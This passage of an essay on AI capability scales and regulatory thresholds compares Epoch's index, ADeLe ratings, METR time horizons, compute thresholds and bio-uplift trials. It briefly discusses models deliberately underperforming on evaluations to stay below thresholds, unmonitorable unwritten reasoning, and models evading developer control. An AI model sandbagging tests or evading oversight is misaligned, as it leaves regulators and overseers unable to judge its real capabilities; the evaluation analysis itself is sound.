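expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the item response model with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

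Suppose one model has taken benchmarks X and Y, and another has taken Y and Z. Their scores on Y show which model is more capable and by roughly how much. That makes it possible to estimate how much harder Z is than X, although neither model took both. Ho and colleagues do this for all models and benchmarks at once:

1. They collect scores, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. This gave 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.
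2. They start with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1.
3. They adjust all these numbers together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. They give WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without this step, infinitely many scales would fit the scores equally well.

Epoch AI then stretches the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One value of C gives a predicted score on every benchmark. The capabilities in this table are estimates by Ho and colleagues, and the last two benchmarks are invented:

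| | C | WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | Medium benchmark (D = 2, α = 4) | Hard benchmark (D = 3, α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 86% | 32% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 93% | 26% |

WinoGrande barely separates the three models, and the hard benchmark barely separates the weaker two. Together the benchmarks cover a much wider range of ability than any one of them.

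The formula predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The largest errors cluster by model family. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that developers train for different strengths. They compared developers, not architectures, so the errors don't show how well the formula would fit a new architecture.

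Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In one example it gives, a model with a general value of 155 has the mathematics scores expected of a model at 160. The cybersecurity index is the most useful for a threshold. It includes many tests that the general index leaves out, and it can rate a model that has too few results for a general value. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general value even if it is very capable in its own field.

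A high value also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest values on the index.

### Values that move

Epoch AI recalculates everything when it adds results, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. A model just below a legal limit could cross it because of another company's release. A regulator could prevent this by freezing the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and calculating only the new model's capability. For a score s on one benchmark, that is

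C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

On the medium benchmark above, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.01 to C, or about a quarter of an index point, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.18, or about 4 points. As models approach full marks, a few mislabelled questions could decide whether they cross the threshold. The regulator would have to add harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones, which again allows the values to change. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated it for the newest ones, because so few models do well on them.

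The choice of benchmarks gives each ability a weight, whether or not anyone intends it. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count about twice as much, although the questions and answers would be the same.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's version of the index, which Kaplan used in his reply to OpenAI, is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Even if two indexes share two fixed points, those points set only where the scale starts and how large its units are. All other values depend on the benchmarks and models in the calculation, as Epoch AI's example of 155 and 160 illustrates. An independent reconstruction in 2026 kept Epoch AI's fixed points but used different benchmarks, and got different values for the leading models. Anthropic's index also includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't normally test.

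A private index is safer for comparing growth rates, because the ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the index's starting point or units. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public case for this conclusion relies heavily on Anthropic's index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

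Detecting a change in the rate of progress is difficult even with full data. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of the rate, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the rate had not changed.

### Four abilities, with people on the same scale

Of all test-takers, people differ most from a transformer, and a single index can't place them correctly. Most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. An August 2026 extension of the index therefore rated each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. It also added nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts.

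The four abilities are abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long step-by-step tasks, and older kinds of question-answering. This version predicted scores held back from the calculation far better than a single index did. Which models an "expert level" cut-off would catch also depends heavily on the ability. On abstract reasoning, the best models were above average people but below experts. On long tasks, they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist. On scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 was above every human group, because those tests reward a breadth of recall that no single expert has. An expert-level cut-off on scientific knowledge would have caught all of those models, so it would have given a regulator almost no help in identifying the dangerous ones.

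The extension needs more data than anyone has collected. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and at first, repeated runs of the calculation identified different sets of four abilities. The runs identified the same abilities only after the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently. The assumption about improvement also fits poorly when the architecture changes, because a new design may lose an ability that its predecessor had.

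### Rating what each question demands

Another method rates test questions by what they demand, instead of comparing models with one another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, each from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven of these are mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. The resulting set of tests is called ADeLe.

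To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, the researchers use only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level than natural science. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, they used about 3,800 questions and got an ability of 4.3.

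The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, because nearly all the questions on the test would then be hard. Its share of correct answers at each difficulty level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

Adding another model to the study doesn't change a model's result either, because the ratings describe the questions and the curve uses only that model's answers. A cut-off at level 4 in natural science would therefore stay where it was however many new models came out. In the Epoch index, by contrast, every model's scores help determine how difficult the benchmarks are, and so affect every other model's value.

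Zhou and colleagues measured 15 models from three families: OpenAI's, Meta's Llama, and a series that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Knowledge across fields depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information, and working out what people think, though only about 300 questions tested this last skill.

Such profiles can show differences that a total score hides. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model answered 69.8% of all questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 30 times as large, answered 68.3%. The general pattern suggests the small model relies more on reasoning and the large one more on knowledge. These differences come from size and training, since the study compared no recurrent or diffusion models.

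### How far the ratings can be trusted

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the ratings predict success on individual questions. They trained a simple program for each model that uses only the ratings to estimate the chance of a correct answer. Their measure of accuracy is the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1:

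| Questions used for the check | Program using ratings | Language model trained to predict success |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The ratings program's accuracy fell to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The drop was larger for reasoning models than for most other models. That accuracy is high enough to help choose which tests to run, but too low to replace a test of a dangerous ability.

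The ratings come from GPT-4o, which followed written descriptions with three examples for each level. Five people also rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to the consensus they reached after discussion. This agreement shows that people understand the scales in the same way, but there is no correct answer to check the ratings against. If a newer model rated the questions more strictly, every ability score would shift. A regulator would need to keep one set of ratings, or have the old and new raters score the same questions and correct for the difference.

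A rating also describes what a question seems to demand, which may not be what is difficult for a new architecture. A question asking for a birth year mentioned 4,000 tokens earlier would probably get low ratings on most dimensions, yet Allen-Zhu's recurrent models often failed such questions. Evaluators could look for this problem in the results. The ratings are a poor guide to a model if its success doesn't fall steadily as the rated demand rises, or if it fails many questions that its abilities should cover.

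Measured abilities above level 5 are uncertain because they depend partly on an assumption used to fit the curve. The best models still succeed on a good share of level 5 questions, so the level at which they would succeed half the time lies beyond the questions in the test. To estimate that level, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the total weight in the fit. Harder questions would fix this, and the scales have no upper limit, but someone would first have to write and rate those questions.

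### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For each model, it picks suitable agent software using a few practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified notation is

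ln(P / (1 − P)) = u − v × log₂(t)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and u and v are numbers METR estimates for the model. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by v, and the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of u/v. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and v = 0.6 would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, so a threshold stated in hours also has to state the success rate.

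A 50% success rate can describe quite different behaviour on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose task was in the first group would find the model completely reliable.

The estimates for recent models are very uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Even at the faster rate, the interval covers more than a year of progress. Thresholds of 8, 16 and 40 hours would all fall inside it.

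The interval is wide because the test has few long tasks and the latest models complete most of them. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". New tasks are expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of work.

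Changing the tasks has not disrupted the scale so far. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks and new testing software, it remeasured 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. It left out some early models, such as GPT-3, because testing them would have required substantial changes to the software.

### Whether human time orders difficulty the same way for every model

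The time a task takes humans works as a common unit only if longer tasks are harder for every model in much the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's original method estimates how steeply each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, giving each model its own slope. A single slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

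With a shared v, the curves of two models never cross. The model with the longer 50% horizon also has the longer 80% horizon, so their ranking doesn't depend on the success rate chosen. This supports using one scale for those 26 models. It is weaker evidence about a new architecture, partly because a shared value may predict better simply by avoiding the errors in 26 separate estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal proportional increases in human time don't mean equal increases in difficulty. For AI, a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold at 10 minutes would have separated models with almost the same ability. Current models are far past that range, but there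 could be another range, among tasks that take days or weeks, where difficulty barely rises with length. Finding out would require many tasks of that length.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) calculates how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon would become 7 or 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the threshold as success on a list of named tasks and giving the hours only as a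 description.

A time horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't apply to another. METR found that horizons in other domains grew similarly but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of laboratory work. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and models do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

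METR's definition of a task also affects comparisons between architectures. It excludes long jobs that divide into independent pieces, such as searching ten million words for a few details. Purely recurrent models are weakest at searching long texts, so excluding these jobs could make them look more capable than they are. But METR's typical long task is fixing a complicated program, which requires remembering at each step what has already failed. A recurrent model with poor recall might do badly at that too, unless its software let it keep notes.

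Architecture could matter even more when models can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a separate set of tasks and put the model's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour. A network that repeats its internal steps many times before answering, as the Tiny Recursive Model does on puzzles, might reach a long time horizon without writing out its reasoning. Unwritten reasoning is harder to monitor, so a safety threshold might need a separate limit for it.

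### Which scale suits a cut-off

The Epoch index and METR's horizon broadly agree on how capable models are. Ho and colleagues found that the index explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula,

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

gives GPT-5 about three hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agreement to within a factor of two is useful for following progress but too loose for a legal limit. The scales also have different strengths:

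| | Epoch index | ADeLe | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Values shift when Epoch AI adds results | Other models have no effect, but a new rater could | Sensitive to human times and to the choice of tasks |
| Dangerous skills | Separate index for cybersecurity | No direct tests, but the ratings can describe any written task | Cybersecurity and machine learning |
| Room at the top | No maximum, but needs new benchmarks | Few questions hard enough for the best models | Unreliable above 16 hours |
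| Protection against gaming | Many benchmarks and some independent testing | Draws on published benchmarks | Some private tasks, and people review suspicious runs |

Developers now have reasons to push these numbers up. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models train harder for benchmarks than others do, which would make those models look stronger than they are. Under a threshold, some developers would want lower numbers. A model trained to fail every ADeLe question above level 3 would look like a weaker model, because its success would fall with difficulty as expected. On METR's tasks, a model could give up early. METR's reviewers look for cheating that raises scores and check that the model had enough computing budget, but deliberate failure leaves less evidence. As Kaplan argued, a developer would find it harder to lower its score on an index such as Epoch AI's without selling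 a worse product.

The Epoch index is the most practical of the three for deciding which models need closer testing, provided that the regulator freezes the benchmarks for a set period and uses the cybersecurity index alongside the general one. Before relying on the Epoch index for a new architecture, evaluators could run ADeLe to check that the model fails where its profile predicts. A time horizon is more suitable when the concern is that a model could carry out a long attack or research project by itself.

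None of these scales measures practical help with a biological weapon, so a threshold for such help still needs its own test. ADeLe could make that test easier to design, because evaluators could rate the written steps of a harmful procedure without asking any model to carry them out, then compare the ratings with a model's abilities. If a step demanded level 5 in applied science and the model's ability was 3, that step would probably be an obstacle, and a hands-on test could focus on it.

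## Thresholds already in laws and company policies

Lawmakers and AI companies have set thresholds without a perfect scale. Laws mostly use training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. Company policies describe a model's possible effects, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Neither kind of rule mentions architecture, but training compute depends heavily on it.

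### The European and Californian lines

The EU AI Act places extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (wording as of 27 July 2026), a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by benchmarks or other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

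The Act therefore uses the operation count as a shortcut for judging capability. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest the presumption for a model above the threshold. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises whenever the best models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

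SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria the Commission must weigh when it classifies a model itself, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. It also refers to separate thresholds for each kind of input and output, such as biological sequences. European law thus already allows different thresholds for different classes of model, although it sorts them by their inputs and outputs rather than by architecture.

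California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the law defines a separate group of large developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, and aims most of its requirements at them. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

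California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to classify a model that falls below the threshold. In the law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarises, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. The California Department of Technology has collected public comments and will send the legislature recommendations, which could include a new definition of "frontier model".

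### How architecture changes the count

A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router leaves most parameters idle for any given token, so they add nothing to the count. Here are two models trained on the same amount of text:

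| | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | 400 billion | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Mixture of experts | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |

Only the dense model crosses 10²⁵. The mixture-of-experts model has two and a half times as many parameters, and if the formula counted all of them, it would give 9 × 10²⁵ for that model, more than for the dense one.

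The two rows are close to two real models: Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is dense, and Kimi K2, a mixture of experts from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 is much better at programming, although its training took less than a tenth of the compute. It is also a year newer and had different data and later training, so architecture explains only part of the difference. But a regulator relying only on the European presumption would have examined Llama-3.1-405B and not Kimi K2.

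Transformers perform more operations per token when the training texts are longer. For a dense model of this size with 126 layers of width 16,384, comparing each token with the earlier ones adds about 4% to the count when the texts are 8,192 tokens long and about 68% when they are 131,072. A recurrent layer performs the same number of operations per token at any text length, so a hybrid trained on the same long texts would have a lower total. The short formula also undercounts operations in networks that reuse their parameters. If a model passes each token through the same block ten times, that block performs ten times as many operations as the formula gives.

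A single compute threshold would be strict for diffusion models, though lenient for mixtures of experts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model that worked on the whole text at once needed 12.8 times as much compute as a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. If that multiple held at large scale, a diffusion model at the European threshold would predict text about as well as a left-to-right model trained with 8 × 10²³ operations.

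The legal definitions differ too. California counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the European text mentions only floating-point ones. If the European text is read literally, a developer could stay under its threshold by doing much of the training in integer arithmetic, though California would count all of those operations.

Developers can also transfer abilities from a large model to a small one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's output. If the dense model above were used to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, the second run would take only 4.8 × 10²² operations. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the original model's compute also counts toward whether the small one is a general-purpose model. This is sensible because the small model's abilities come partly from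 the larger run.

### The case for compute and the case against

A compute threshold can give earlier warning than any test of the finished model, because a developer knows the compute figure before the model exists. The AI Act gives companies two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold. California's law covers developers as soon as they start a training run that will cross its threshold.

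Compute is also hard to dispute, because an auditor can calculate it from the hardware without knowing the network's design. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The auditor doesn't need to choose test questions or find the best agent software, and the developer can't lower the figure by training the model to answer badly.

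The case against compute thresholds became much stronger in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new benchmark records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

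Most of the year's models from one leading developer were therefore not "frontier models" under the Californian definition. A reply to backslashN's post points out that the statement could still be true if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. If so, the law still covers the models that matter most. backslashN, however, concludes that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may stop working, because smaller clusters could soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

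In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic that uses a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵. He argued that it would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right, because computing keeps getting cheaper. A threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude those startups, but it would also exclude most of the Claude models.

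Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. More efficient hardware is an argument for raising it, because as computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models reach any fixed threshold.

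Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Compute alone predicts these poorly when designs differ as much as the two in the table. Regulators could use the efficiency multiples from controlled experiments to set a separate compute threshold for each architecture, but those thresholds would soon be out of date. Among diffusion models alone, the multiple varies about fourfold with block size and network design.

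California may rely less on compute in future. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. A small developer with an efficient design would then have to meet the baseline too. The drawback is that many harmless models would need checking, which a compute threshold was meant to avoid.

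### A lower line for biological models

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, is one precedent for separate compute thresholds. It required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

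A lower threshold makes sense for these models because they can become useful to biologists without learning to write essays or code. ESM3, a protein model from 2024 with 98 billion parameters, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. That is ten times the order's threshold for biological models but a hundredth of its general threshold.

The order sorted models by their training data. ESM3 is a transformer, so a rule that sorted models by architecture would have grouped it with chatbots. Training data is the better basis for a separate threshold because it reveals more about which harms a model could contribute to.

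The word "primarily" left a gap. A developer could train a general model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and spend a tenth of them on biological sequences without crossing either threshold, even though the biological training alone would use 90 times the lower one. Applying the lower threshold to only the operations spent on biological sequences, regardless of what else the model learned, would have closed this gap.

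### Thresholds defined by effects

Senate Bill 53 leaves capability thresholds to large developers, who must publish them, and defines the catastrophic risks they must consider. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives the government ways to check what they claim.

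The main company policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three have changed several times. In their 2025 versions, the first serious thresholds were roughly these:

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | No formal threshold, but a promise to keep assessing the risk |
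| OpenAI (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

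This wording doesn't depend on how a model works inside, and it contains no numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could agree on everything a model can do and still classify it differently. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7%, Anthropic would have to decide whether that is "significant" and OpenAI whether it is "meaningful". OpenAI would first have to work out what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind would need to know how many people try. If each success caused 1,000 deaths, the model would add 200 expected deaths a year with ten attempts a year, but only two a year with one attempt a decade.

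The three companies' biology thresholds are similar in kind, since each depends on how much a model helps people with limited skill or resources. Their cyber thresholds have less in common. If defenders were using equally good models to fix flaws in their systems, a model that automated attacks on ordinary company networks could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

### Ruling a danger out

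Companies often apply safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology, also as a precaution.

This habit makes architecture relevant again. A developer with years of test results on transformers may be able to show that a new transformer is safely below the threshold. It would have much less evidence about an unfamiliar design, so under the same rule that design should get safeguards at a lower level of measured ability. The extra caution seems right to begin with, but it should shrink as evidence accumulates.

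Anthropic's more recent decisions also rest on judgement. The company now has a lower biological threshold for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Such a jump may be more likely when a developer changes the architecture, because earlier models are then a poorer guide to the next one.

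### One protocol for several developers

Governments can avoid some of these differences by running their own tests on models from several developers. In December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and compared it with GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best of the other models solved 35%.

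Those scores are comparable because the models were tested under a shared protocol, but 40 challenges are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the ten-point gap between the two models is about 11 points. A pass mark of 40% would have passed one model and failed the other because of a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In September 2025, the US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a broader comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, but they also differ from the American models in data and training, so the gaps can't be attributed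 to architecture alone.

Neither comparison had a cut-off with consequences. Both show that a government body can use one set of tasks to test different designs from competing companies, although the same interface may suit some models better than others. California could build on this. It has passed a law creating a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and the Governor has ordered state agencies to introduce it faster. But if each organisation chose its own tests, developers could choose the organisation with the easiest tests.

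### Trials with human novices

When a threshold concerns how much a model helps people, testers can measure how well people perform. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The uplift is the difference in success rates between the two groups. Testers don't need to know anything about the model's architecture, because they score the participants' results rather than the model's answers.

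*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which together model the main steps of producing a virus. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no scientific instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

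Four of the 77 people who had AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 who did not (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures slightly favoured the group with models. In cell culture, one of the three main tasks, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The group with models also typically finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

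These modest gains contrast with the results of written tests. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. In Anthropic's trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Their participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Models would have crossed a threshold set at expert level on a written test long before they helped novices much in the laboratory.

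The trial has limits as a test for a threshold. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and two of the companies released new models before it ended, so its results don't measure the capability of any single model. The results also depend on the test set-up, since a better interface or more training could have produced a larger effect from the same models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

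If the threshold is a tripling of the success rate, the models probably did not cross it, because the upper end of the trial's range is 2.62. The trial is inconclusive if the threshold is a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected.

A more precise trial would take far more of participants' time. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 23,000 hours in total. A trial of the same design would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, which would take roughly 100,000 hours if they all attended every session. Comparing two models would take even more people, about 680 per model to distinguish one that brings success to 10% from one that brings it to 15%.

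Such a trial is also too slow for deciding whether a developer may use a newly trained model. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, by which time newer models existed. Kaplan's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research is only days long.

Uplift trials are more useful for checking the cheaper tests that regulators would use day to day. A trial every year or two could include models with different architectures but similar scores on a written test. If novices gained about the same amount from each model, evaluators could use one cut-off on that test with more confidence. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step measure would help because it records partial progress, which gives some information even about the large majority of participants who never finish.
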